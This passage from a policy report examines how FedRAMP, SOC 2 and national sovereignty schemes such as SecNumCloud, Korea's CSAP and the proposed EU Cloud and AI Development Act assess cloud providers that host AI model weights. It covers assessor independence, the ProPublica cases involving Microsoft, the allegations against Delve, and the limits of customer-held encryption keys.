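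One indicator calls for the provider to persistently review its machines to make sure they limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. On the Rev5 route, a provider might write that its firewalls block unapproved connections. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses the same example to explain two further steps. The provider verifies the control by showing that the firewall rules are in place, preferably by letting the assessor see how it deploys them. It then validates the control by showing that the firewalls block traffic, for instance with figures on how much they stopped.

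Under 20x, FedRAMP lists the incident reporting control, IR-6, beside an indicator that has the provider persistently review how well its incident procedures work. A Rev5 description could simply state that staff must report incidents within an hour, whereas for the 20x indicator a provider might measure how long staff took to report each incident and drill over the past year.

A single indicator can replace a lot of paperwork. The indicator on least privilege, for example, corresponds to 52 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53. But FedRAMP 20x is more complex than its short list of indicators suggests. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) explains that the agency cut the indicators from 60 to 46 mainly by moving ten into its other rules and merging four on staff training into one. It also warns that more than 150 other rules apply to providers.

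How often a provider must check its system depends on its class and route. The intervals below come from FedRAMP.

| Route and class | Machines and software | Everything else, such as staff procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 20x, Class A | Every month (recommended) | No set interval |
| 20x, Class B | Every 7 days | Every 3 months |
| 20x, Class C | Every 3 days | Every 3 months |
| Rev5, Class B | Every month (recommended) | Every 3 months |
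| Rev5, Classes C and D | Every month | Every 3 months |

FedRAMP has not set an interval for automated checks for Class D on the 20x route. It planned to pilot that class between October 2026 and March 2027. If a provider's checks stop working, the provider must treat the failure as a security flaw and fix it. FedRAMP also requires applicants to submit a package showing the state of their service within the previous seven days.

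An outside assessor examines every indicator once a year for Classes B, C and D. The assessor has to check the technical measures themselves, including code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots.

Rev5 assessors have to check only a core list of controls each year, but they must assess every control at least once every three years and recheck any that failed last time. The yearly list for Classes C and D includes physical access and firmware integrity but not process isolation (SC-39), which helps keep tenants' programs separate. An AI host on the Rev5 route could therefore go up to three years without an outside check of that control. FedRAMP recommends assessing every control every year, and agencies that put sensitive models on shared chips would be wise to require this.

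### The 20x pilots

FedRAMP tested the 20x approach in two pilots. The first, for low-impact services, ran from April to September 2025 and was open to anyone. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the program received 26 complete packages, more than it had expected, and finished reviewing only 13 during the pilot. A government shutdown then delayed the remaining reviews. The *Recap* describes some submissions as excellent and others as "terribly confusing". None of the participants was interested in actively reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2.

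The second pilot tested the moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP limited it to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services it had prioritised, and a few other kinds of service it considered a critical need. According to AWS, participants had to automate the checks for at least 70% of the indicators. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). It authorised the first group on 6 March and six more services by 27 April.

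FedRAMP (2025) reported in December that three AI services had qualified for priority and that it expected to authorise them at the low level in January. FedRAMP acted as the assessor itself for the first time. The White House budget office wanted agencies across the government to adopt such tools quickly, and FedRAMP offered to take officials through the evidence in person.

Assessors in the second pilot liked working closely with providers but complained that they didn't know how deeply to test or how much of each system to cover. FedRAMP agreed that they needed more guidance. The problem is partly deliberate. FedRAMP writes in *Key Security Indicators*, its introduction to the indicators, that it is "intentionally vague" about what providers should do for each one because providers' services vary so much.

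That flexibility lets providers use tests that suit their systems, but two providers can then meet the same indicator with very different evidence. One AI host might show that its firewalls block a few forbidden connections, while another might test whether anyone can copy a large file out of the machines that hold model weights. The final rules require assessors to examine effectiveness but don't set a minimum sample or a standard set of tests. A foreign government reading the results would need to see the tests as well as the scores.

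The pilots also provide little evidence about companies that run their own data centres. The largest group of applicants in the first pilot sold compliance software. The first three services in the second pilot were Confluent (data streaming), Meridian (staff training) and Paramify (compliance tools). FedRAMP designed 20x for cloud-native services, which often run on infrastructure that another company secures. FedRAMP still has to decide what to do about platforms that aren't cloud-native.

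This matters for neoclouds, many of which run their own hardware. FedRAMP links none of the 46 indicators to SP 800-53's families on physical protection or maintenance. One indicator calls for cryptographic checks of machine integrity, and a provider could use remote attestation as evidence. But someone with physical access to a server can defeat remote attestation with the TEE.fail attack. An agency that puts valuable weights on such a service should ask for a separate assessment of the building and the people who repair the machines.

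### Assessors who depend on the provider

In FedRAMP, as in most of these schemes, the provider hires and pays its assessor. An assessor may lose the client if it reports too many problems, but it may also lose its accreditation if the government notices that it reported too few. A March 2026 ProPublica investigation of GCC High, Microsoft's office services for US agencies and contractors with sensitive data, shows how hard it can be to get a frank assessment under this arrangement.

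The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after Microsoft's assessor and the department's own staff had reviewed it. FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft provided only part of the information. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process.

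A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a warning about unknown risks. The reviewers noted that refusing authorisation would affect several agencies already using it.

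A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted as early as 2020 that they struggled to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in an official report. If the reviewer's account is right, an agency that read only the official report got a more favourable picture than the assessors gave in private.

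Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put the firm on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

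Microsoft's complaint about the missing standard is reasonable, and it resembles the assessors' complaint about 20x. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why Microsoft could not satisfy reviewers in three years when its main competitors could. FedRAMP also weakened its position by letting agencies use GCC High throughout the review, because each new user made a refusal more disruptive. A time limit on using services still under review would reduce the pressure to approve them.

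The government's independence was also in question. The Justice Department official who approved GCC High later pressed FedRAMP to authorise it, and Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between the two.

The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, denies that professional auditors have an inherent conflict of interest when providers pay them for assessments. It says assessors should put problems in formal findings so that the provider can fix them. It also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". But FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, and many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, so the assessor paid by the provider may be the only outside expert who examines the service closely.

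The newer rules change the assessor's job in ways that could strengthen or weaken independence. During the second 20x pilot, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* prohibited assessors from recommending whether a service should pass, which removed the statement a provider would most want to influence. On the older route, where an agency sponsors the provider, assessors usually still give a full recommendation, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

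FedRAMP also lets assessors advise the providers they assess, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. Advice can lead to quick improvements, but assessors may have to judge their own suggested fixes the following year.

Governments could assign assessors themselves and charge providers a standard fee. South Korea goes further by having a public agency do the checking. FedRAMP's direct assessments of AI services also remove the commercial pressure, but they leave a small agency testing services it has promised to authorise quickly. An outside review of a few of those assessments each year would be a reasonable safeguard.

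### Microsoft's digital escorts

An audit can also miss a problem because the provider never describes it, as happened with Microsoft's digital escorts. The Defense Department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, so it began using the escorts about a decade ago, according to ProPublica.

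An engineer in China opened a request to fix something in the department's cloud. A cleared escort in the United States took the request, met the engineer in a video call, and pasted the engineer's commands into the government's system. One contractor advertised the escort job at a starting rate of $18 an hour and listed technical skills as preferred but not required. An escort at that contractor said its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month.

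Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said the escorts "would have no idea" if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious. But he said the arrangement provided a recording and a witness, and limited which systems an engineer could disrupt. ProPublica didn't establish that anyone had used the access for an attack.

Microsoft responded that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts to protect sensitive data, and that an internal process called Lockbox reviewed requests. It said it followed government requirements and had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department, and reported that the plan did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft declined to comment on such omissions, according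 to ProPublica.

The control catalogue already had a suitable requirement in NIST's maintenance guidance, which calls for escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. An assessor who sampled maintenance records would have found a cleared American at every session, and an automated check would have shown only commands from approved accounts. Somebody could have tested whether the escorts were qualified by giving a few of them a harmful command and seeing whether they stopped it.

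In September 2025, the department banned cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems, a practice Microsoft had already ended. ProPublica reported that the department also required suppliers to keep a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers. The record should help investigators after an incident.

Microsoft had used similar arrangements in other government clouds, and ProPublica confirmed this for GCC, a cheaper version of GCC High. Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China were also servicing GCC High, even though the department bars foreigners from such work. They had not learned of the practice from FedRAMP's long review or the assessors' reports. Microsoft acknowledged that its written plan for the department had omitted it, but said it had informed officials before 2020. The company has since stopped using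 engineers in China for any US government system.

### Faked evidence and careless audits

The assessors in the GCC High case at least examined a real system. In March 2026, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, an American start-up that uses AI to automate compliance work, of helping companies get audit reports without a real audit. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that its partner auditors signed off on conclusions Delve had written. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

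Some similarity between audit reports is normal, because auditors use standard wording and small software companies often have similar systems. Identical findings about supposedly different tests would be much harder to explain. The claims against Delve come from a leaked spreadsheet and unnamed customers. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the accusations led one of Delve's backers, the start-up programme Y Combinator, to quietly drop the company. A summary by the Mexican university UDLAP reports that Delve said its document templates were only starting points. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and offered free new audits, and its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short".

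More broadly, an audit firm may depend on a software company for clients. KPMG, itself an audit firm, warns of undue influence and self-interest when auditors have business ties with the makers of SOC 2 tools. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* adds that auditors may lose their independence if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the company that refers clients to them promises those clients a good result.

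The AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work to look more closely at SOC 2. Its vice president Carl Mayes said some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms without using their own judgement, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. But these reviews happen only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a careless firm could issue hundreds of reports before anyone examined its work.

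Weak SOC 2 reports can affect government customers too. FedRAMP accepts a Type II report from the past 12 months as the basis for Class A, its class for low-stakes uses. Applicants must also provide verified records of the audit engagement and explain how they address seven of the indicators. A genuine report from a poor auditor would meet these requirements, so agencies should still check who signed it.

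Providers can also deceive a competent assessor. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. It accuses her of hiding defects in the firm's cloud platform from assessors and telling others to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture says it reported the matter itself, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Automated checks would make it harder to deceive assessors with a staged demonstration, because the provider would also have to falsify months of results. They would help less if the person staging the demonstration also controlled the checks.

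### Whether certified providers have fewer breaches

The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic measures such as patching and access control, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate. To measure the certificate's own effect, a researcher would have to compare companies that had similar security before some of them applied. Because Cyber Essentials covers ordinary office systems, the figure is also weak evidence about whether a FedRAMP or C5 audit makes a large cloud safer.

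Cloud providers are harder to study. The biggest ones hold most of the same certificates, so there is no good comparison group, and providers disclose their flaws unevenly. There are also too few cloud services. Suppose 2% of uncertified services had a serious breach each year and certification halved that rate. A one-year study would need roughly 2,300 services in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in about ten years.

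Individual breaches cannot show whether certification improves security either. The Chinese hackers who took officials' email in 2023 got into GCC, which FedRAMP had authorised, so certification does not rule out a serious intrusion. But GCC might have been even less secure without the review.

FedRAMP will soon have better data, because it will hold 20x providers' indicator results alongside their incident reports. Researchers could test whether services that fail certain checks, or take longer to fix the failures, later have more incidents. They would not need an uncertified group, because they would be comparing certified services with one another. Allied governments could get a larger sample by pooling their data if they recorded failures and incidents in the same way.

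## Ownership, foreign law and government access

A provider can pass every audit and still have to obey a government its customers distrust. Alibaba Cloud, for example, advertises ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a C5 audit report, as its American competitors do, but few allied governments would give it sensitive data on that basis. Many allied governments have therefore added sovereignty requirements, which concern who owns a provider, where its equipment and staff are located, and which country's laws it must obey. They disagree about whether these requirements should apply only to suppliers from adversary states or also to companies from allied countries.

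### What governments fear

Arguments about foreign clouds often mix up the dangers of compelled disclosure, compelled shutdown and covert access. A measure that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

Compelled disclosure happens when a government legally orders a provider to hand over a customer's data. Europeans worry most about the US CLOUD Act of 2018. American prosecutors had demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply to data held in Ireland. Congress ended the dispute by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another valid order, and the provider can contest it in court. Such an order could in principle cover a customer's prompts or stored model weights.

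Other countries claim similar powers. In 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order for OVHcloud, a French provider that also does business in Canada, to hand over data it stored outside Canada to police.

In a compelled shutdown, a government forces a provider to cut off a customer. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denies that it suspended its services to the court. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored the service when Nayara went to court. EU law can therefore also interrupt a cloud service in a friendly country.

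Covert access means that a government reads data or alters a system without the customer's knowledge. It might use a secret legal power, informal pressure or a recruited employee. ITIF cites legal analysis suggesting that a Chinese company would struggle to refuse a direct request from the security services, but acknowledges that little is public about how often the services make such requests or what they obtain. Secrecy is also a problem among allies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act stops companies from publicising the demands they receive, and ITIF says the Act can also make them hold back security improvements while the government reviews a demand.

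### Does a provider's nationality matter?

ITIF and the Atlantic Council both think that nationality and location are poor substitutes for security. Attackers look for weak passwords and unpatched servers, and local ownership fixes neither. ITIF points out that one of the most notorious thefts of US government data was from machines on agencies' own premises. It also considers it contradictory for countries to trust each other with their defence but not with their cloud services. Brackett adds that policy debates often focus on what the provider can see, at the expense of keeping adversaries out.

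Sovereignty requirements can also weaken security. A customer that has to leave a large provider for a small local one may lose the protection of a security team that sees attacks worldwide. ITIF cites an estimate that the ownership and location rules once planned for the EU's cloud certificate would cost EU economies between $31 billion and $659 billion a year within two years. That range is too wide to be much help in judging whether the rules are worth their cost. Amazon's cloud business, which would lose customers under such rules, helped pay for ITIF's report.

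France and other supporters of its SecNumCloud scheme reply that no security control protects a customer from a lawful order to the company that runs the control. A well-managed provider might even obey a foreign court faster and more fully than a careless one. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal and public affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

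The United States accepts part of this reasoning when its own secrets are involved. The Defense Department's staffing rules, which Microsoft's digital escorts were meant to satisfy, depend on nationality and residence. This makes it hard to argue that nationality should be irrelevant to the French government.

Governments that exclude suppliers from adversary states argue instead that nobody can audit the risk. An auditor can establish what a system does today, but cannot tell from past records whether Beijing will later order a change, perhaps during a war, through an update that looks ordinary and carries a genuine signature. ITIF reports that US officials worry about China being able to "flick the switch" on services connected to it.

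ITIF wants governments to publish more evidence before they adopt sweeping bans. That is fair for ordinary commercial services, but for a power grid or a military AI system, waiting for proof could mean acting only after the damage is done. Taken alone, though, the argument about future orders would rule out every foreign supplier, because any government could pass a bad law next year. The argument is stronger when limited to countries where courts cannot stop such an order. It then distinguishes China from the United States fairly clearly, though it does little to address the concerns of Europeans who fear orders that American courts would uphold.

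The French argument seems right about shutdown and about data the provider can read. ITIF's argument is stronger on theft by outsiders, which is probably the more common danger for most agencies. Governments would do better to say which danger a rule addresses than to label a provider trusted or untrusted.

### National rules

France's SecNumCloud sets the best-known ownership limits. A qualified provider must have its head office in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of its capital or voting rights individually and 39% collectively. The current version dates from 2022 and, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, contains explicit criteria for immunity from the CLOUD Act and from FISA 702, a US surveillance law aimed at foreigners abroad. French law requires central government projects that handle sensitive data to use a service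 with this immunity, which in practice means a SecNumCloud-qualified service.

The ownership limits do not stop a provider from depending on foreign technology. S3NS and Bleu are French companies whose cloud services run on Google's and Microsoft's technology, respectively. An American court would find it harder to order them to open their files, but they still need Google or Microsoft to repair and update the software. Hogan Lovells notes that France's cybersecurity agency has acknowledged the limits of qualifying companies that depend on American technology.

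Germany considers a supplier's ties to foreign governments and its past conduct. Its IT Security Act 2.0, from 2021, lets the government stop operators of critical infrastructure from using certain components. According to ITIF in 2024, officials consider whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer has taken part in activities that harmed public order or security in Germany, the EU or NATO, and whether using the component fits German, EU and NATO security policy. Suppliers must also declare that their products have no features that someone could exploit maliciously. The security policy criterion gives ministers a lot of discretion, so a supplier can't know in advance that it will pass.

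The Czech Republic's recommendation for 5G mobile networks is more specific. Its criteria include whether the supplier and its owners are in an EU or NATO country, and whether that country has joined agreements on cybercrime, data protection and public procurement. The supplier should also declare that it can legally refuse to disclose customers' confidential information to third parties. Few companies could honestly sign this without reservations, because courts in almost every country can order some disclosure. A more useful declaration would list the laws that could force the company to disclose such information.

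South Korea concentrates on where and how the provider runs its service. Under its Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), providers to the public sector must keep data, equipment and staff in Korea, use Korean encryption methods and have the intelligence service certify their equipment. They also had to use separate machines for government customers. ITIF reported in April 2024 that no foreign provider had a CSAP certificate, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since qualified at the lowest tier, where Korea accepts separation by software instead. Korea thus opened part of the market without a treaty by relaxing one technical rule. ITIF also warns that such rules spread, and Korea's health ministry has applied similar conditions to companies that keep electronic medical records in the cloud.

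In August 2020, the first Trump administration announced "Clean Cloud", a policy based mainly on nationality. It aimed to keep Americans' sensitive data and companies' intellectual property off cloud systems that China and other adversaries could reach. ITIF says the policy had no clear criteria and led to no substantive change.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The most ambitious sovereignty rules are still a proposal. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would set four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The Commission says that three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

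The European Commission's earlier scoring system for cloud purchases, the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), recognises that a service can be subject to EU law on paper while authorities have little practical ability to enforce it. The framework also counts environmental sustainability as part of sovereignty, which broadens the idea well beyond foreign interference. The new levels in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) are narrower, and the table summarises their conditions.

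| Level | Who checks | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider declares that it complies; a national authority reviews larger companies' declarations | Yes, unless its home country makes providers report software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No special rules |
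| 2 | Independent auditor, then national authority | Yes, if it proves that no foreign government or owner can obtain data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | Audits of security-relevant foreign source code; a plan for replacing foreign software |
| 3 | As level 2 | Only from a country the Commission has approved, and with the same proof as level 2 | EU citizens in the EU | As level 2 |
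| 4 | As level 2 | No | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign company may have effective control over how the software develops |

At every level, the provider must be established in the EU, though a subsidiary of a foreign company can qualify. Customer data generally stays in the EU. Public bodies can make exceptions at the first three levels, but not for sensitive data at level 4. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data generated by the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. Levels 2 and 3 also require an EU cybersecurity certificate of at least "substantial" assurance, and level 4 requires a "high" one. National schemes would serve until the long-delayed EU cloud certificate exists.

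Each member state would assess which public activities matter for public order in areas such as energy, health, justice and defence, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. Other public bodies would need only level 1. If an assessment required a public body to change services, it would have at most 12 months to do so. A public body could buy an unrecognised service in exceptional cases, for instance if no suitable recognised service existed or compliance would cost disproportionately more.

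Auditors would trace every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and check whether anyone could block strategic decisions or had gained influence through loans or long supply contracts. This test is harder to evade than SecNumCloud's fixed percentage limits, but a company's lawyers would find the result harder to predict.

#### AI chips and the software rules

The annexes exclude hardware, which would by itself let a European provider run NVIDIA chips at any level. But the annexes' definition of software, taken from an EU law, covers all computer code. On a plain reading, that includes the drivers and firmware the chips need to work.

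From level 2, an independent auditor must be able to examine the source code of security-relevant foreign software. Much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed source, so a provider would need the company's cooperation. At level 4, the provider must show that no foreign company has effective control over the design, maintenance and future of its software. NVIDIA has that control over its own drivers. Unless lawmakers change the text or interpret it loosely, no cloud built on NVIDIA chips could reach level 4, which is meant for the most critical uses, including defence. The Commission should state whether it intends this outcome.

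#### Which allies could qualify

Level 3 seems open to allied providers, but their home countries would have to meet very strict conditions. The Commission could approve a country only if the EU had found that it protects personal data adequately. The country would also need to keep its cloud market and public contracts open to EU providers. It must not have the power to make a provider disrupt a service, withhold advanced technology, or apply sanctions that aren't legitimate under EU or national law.

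The United States would probably fail the conditions for this level because its sanctions bind American companies. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* lists several of the conditions, and Mondaq's version of the article concludes that the CLOUD Act in practice prevents an American company acting alone from qualifying. Other allies would have trouble too. Australia can order a cloud operator to disconnect machines during a serious cyber incident, and Korea's CSAP restricts foreign providers. Britain, Canada and Japan also make their companies apply national sanctions, which could be a problem whenever their lists differed from the EU's.

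An American provider could still take part in level 3 through a partner, because the annexes allow a joint venture between an EU company and a foreign one to qualify, presumably if the EU company has control. That would favour arrangements like S3NS and Bleu. It would also leave Europe dependent on the same American software, although auditors would expect a tested plan for replacing it.

#### Reactions and status

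Level 2 may matter more to American companies than level 3. William Fry reports that the industry sees level 2 as the turning point, and that around a fifth of public-sector workloads are expected to need it. An American provider might have to substantially separate its European operations from the rest of the company to qualify.

Eurosmart (2026), an association for the digital security industry, wants level 3 closed to every foreign-controlled provider. It argues that letting some in would blur the levels and weaken confidence in them. The telecoms association Connect Europe (2026) supports sovereignty requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, calls the EU Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory and warns that it could cause severe market fragmentation (Peters, 2026).

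*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Warso (2026) for the group Open Future, argues that, contrary to CCIA's fears, the Act would more likely preserve the status quo, partly because the stricter levels depend on a finding that an activity contributes to public order. That seems plausible for everyday services. A town hall whose work nobody classified as critical could keep its American provider at level 1, and even a ministry could use level 2 if its provider reorganised. Much would depend on how many activities governments put at levels 3 and 4.

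The Act is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act* page). The rules would apply one year after the Act enters into force, so they cannot take effect before the end of 2027.

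### The proposed Cybersecurity Act revision

A second EU proposal, made by the Commission in January 2026, would replace the EU Cybersecurity Act with a new version that adds powers over supply chains. The Commission could identify countries that pose a serious cybersecurity risk and treat suppliers under their control as high-risk. It could then restrict or ban those suppliers' products in key systems across critical sectors. Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from the most important parts of their networks.

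These powers would reach private companies in critical sectors, whereas the cloud act's levels mainly bind public buyers. They would also work even if an adversary's products can't be audited, because a supplier's status would depend largely on which country controls it rather than on a test of its equipment. A supplier could do little to clear itself by improving its security, so it is important that the Commission publish its reasons for listing a country and review them regularly.

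The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) would also bar high-risk suppliers from assessing products and services for EU certificates. This is a sensible precaution because assessors see detailed information about other companies' weaknesses.

In June 2026, the Commission presented the cloud act as a complement to the revision, which it still described as a proposal. Parliament and the Council have to agree on both texts.

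### How far customer-held keys help

ITIF suggests customer-held encryption keys as a technical safeguard against foreign orders. These keys work well for stored files, but much less well for a model that a machine must decrypt to run.

Suppose a ministry stores its encrypted model weights with a foreign provider and keeps the key on its own premises. An order served on the provider before the ministry releases the key would produce only an encrypted file. Once the ministry has released the key and the model is running, the weights and the staff's prompts are in the memory of a machine that the provider operates, and an administrator could copy them. The ministry could withdraw the key and stop the model if it learned of the order, but a secrecy rule might prevent the provider from telling it.

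Confidential computing closes much of that gap if the ministry releases its key only after remote attestation. An ordinary order for data would then produce nothing readable. A government might still be able to make the provider attack its own hardware, using a method like the one researchers demonstrated in TEE.fail, or make the chip's manufacturer sign altered firmware. Either step would be more drastic than demanding files and would require far more people to keep the secret.

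Encryption keys don't protect a ministry against a shutdown. The ministry can keep a spare copy of the model's weights, but it would have nowhere to run them. Finding enough available AI chips elsewhere could take weeks, so a ministry that fears a shutdown needs reserved capacity with a second provider and should practise moving there. If it uses a company's closed model over the internet, it doesn't have the weights and would have to switch to a different model.

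| Danger | Customer-held keys on an ordinary server | Keys released only to verified protected hardware | A provider under EU control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Protects stored weights, but not weights or prompts in use | Protects both unless someone defeats the hardware | Removes many foreign orders, though fewer if the provider has business abroad |
| Compelled shutdown | None | None | Protects against orders to the provider, but not against losing foreign chips or updates |
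| Covert access | Protects stored copies only | Good against remote access; weak against people inside the building | Reduces foreign pressure on the company, but doesn't stop hackers |

Under the Commission's annexes, auditors of a foreign-controlled company should look for proof that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, "including encrypted data". Customer-held keys alone would not meet this test, because the provider could still hand over an encrypted file. That seems too strict if only the customer holds the key, since the file is then of little use to anyone. The one good justification is that someone who keeps the file can wait for the key to leak or for a weakness in the encryption to emerge.

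### ITIF's legal criteria

ITIF would judge the provider's home government as well as its technology. It first considers whether the country has independent courts and laws that limit official access to data. The World Justice Project, which scores countries on how well they limit their governments' power, placed China 134th of 142. This test of courts and laws is the most useful of ITIF's criteria, because a provider can't rely on its right to refuse an unlawful order if no judge will uphold it.

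Transparency reports offer evidence of how companies handle government demands in practice. In them, a company publishes how many demands it received and how it answered them. Google received 192,408 requests for user information in the second half of 2022 and disclosed at least some information in 79% of cases. Microsoft rejected nearly 24% of law enforcement requests in the same period because they did not meet legal requirements. ITIF reports that Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses published no such reports.

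A high rejection rate in these figures may mean that a company defends its customers or that it receives many badly written requests. Companies also count requests differently, and secrecy laws keep some requests out of the totals. ITIF sensibly proposes a common template. To be useful to government cloud customers, the template should separate demands for business and public-sector data from demands about personal email accounts, which can otherwise dominate the numbers.

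ITIF also counts international agreements, including the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an OECD declaration on government access to personal data, and defence pacts such as NATO. Costa Rica already requires its 5G suppliers to come from countries that have adopted the Budapest Convention's principles. ITIF treats the CLOUD Act agreements that the United States has with Britain and Australia as a positive sign because they give police a transparent route to data abroad. A European who fears American orders for data might see such an agreement as adding to the risk.

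Treaty membership is easy to check but can be misleading. ITIF included India among like-minded countries when India had not joined the Budapest Convention. China has had a mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States since 2001, and ITIF lists such agreements as a positive criterion. ITIF avoids such results by saying that governments should not treat its criteria as an exhaustive checklist. But it gives no weights or pass mark, so two governments could apply the same criteria to the same company and reach different conclusions.

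The last criterion is separation between the company and its home government. Warning signs include laws that put officials in the company's management or give them immediate access to its systems. ITIF wants companies to publish information about their ownership and governance, and the Commission would similarly require them to show it to auditors.

### Three invented providers

Suppose that a Dutch ministry wants to host a valuable AI model and receives three offers.

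The American hyperscaler has a subsidiary in Ireland and data centres across the EU. It holds FedRAMP and C5 audit reports, publishes transparency reports and offers confidential computing, but engineers outside Europe help run its services.

The European neocloud has its head office in Amsterdam and rents out NVIDIA chips. An American investment fund owns 30% of it and can veto its annual budget. The neocloud has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a small security team and a subsidiary in Texas, and it publishes no transparency report.

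The Chinese-owned firm runs a data centre in Frankfurt through a German subsidiary. It holds the same commercial certificates as the hyperscaler and offers remote attestation, but its parent company in China publishes no transparency reports.

| Test | American hyperscaler | European neocloud | Chinese-owned firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent courts in the home country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transparency reports | Yes | No | No |
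| Relevant treaties | Many | Many | Few |
| Separation from the home government | Yes, apart from lawful orders | Yes | Unclear |
| Evidence of strong technical controls | Strong | Limited | Strong |
| EU level 1 | Probably | Yes | No |
| EU level 2 | Only after separating its European business | Possible, with more security evidence and access to NVIDIA's code | No |
| EU level 3 | No, unless it works through an EU-controlled partner | Possible, if it also removes the fund's veto and employs only EU citizens on the service | No |
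| EU level 4 | No | Not with NVIDIA's software, on a strict reading | No |

The hyperscaler does best under ITIF's criteria. Under the EU proposal, its eligibility might be questioned even at level 1. The EU text excludes companies whose home country requires early reports of software flaws to its authorities, and the hyperscaler's regular reports to FedRAMP include flaws that nobody has exploited. The hyperscaler could answer that no law forces it to seek a FedRAMP certificate. The clause is presumably aimed at China, and the Commission should say that reports under a voluntary certification scheme don't count.

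To reach level 2, the hyperscaler would have to move all support for the service into the EU and prove that its parent company could not obtain data or interrupt the service. A promise to fight American orders in court would not be enough.

The neocloud shows why European ownership needs checking. It would fail SecNumCloud because the American fund's 30% stake exceeds the 24% limit. The EU proposal has no fixed limit, but an auditor might decide that the fund's veto over the budget gives it control. Removing the veto would be easier than buying back the shares. The neocloud would also have to show that its Texas subsidiary had no access to European systems, so that an American court could not obtain the data through the subsidiary. None of these changes would improve the neocloud's small security team. If the ministry mainly feared theft by a foreign intelligence service, the hyperscaler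 might still be safer.

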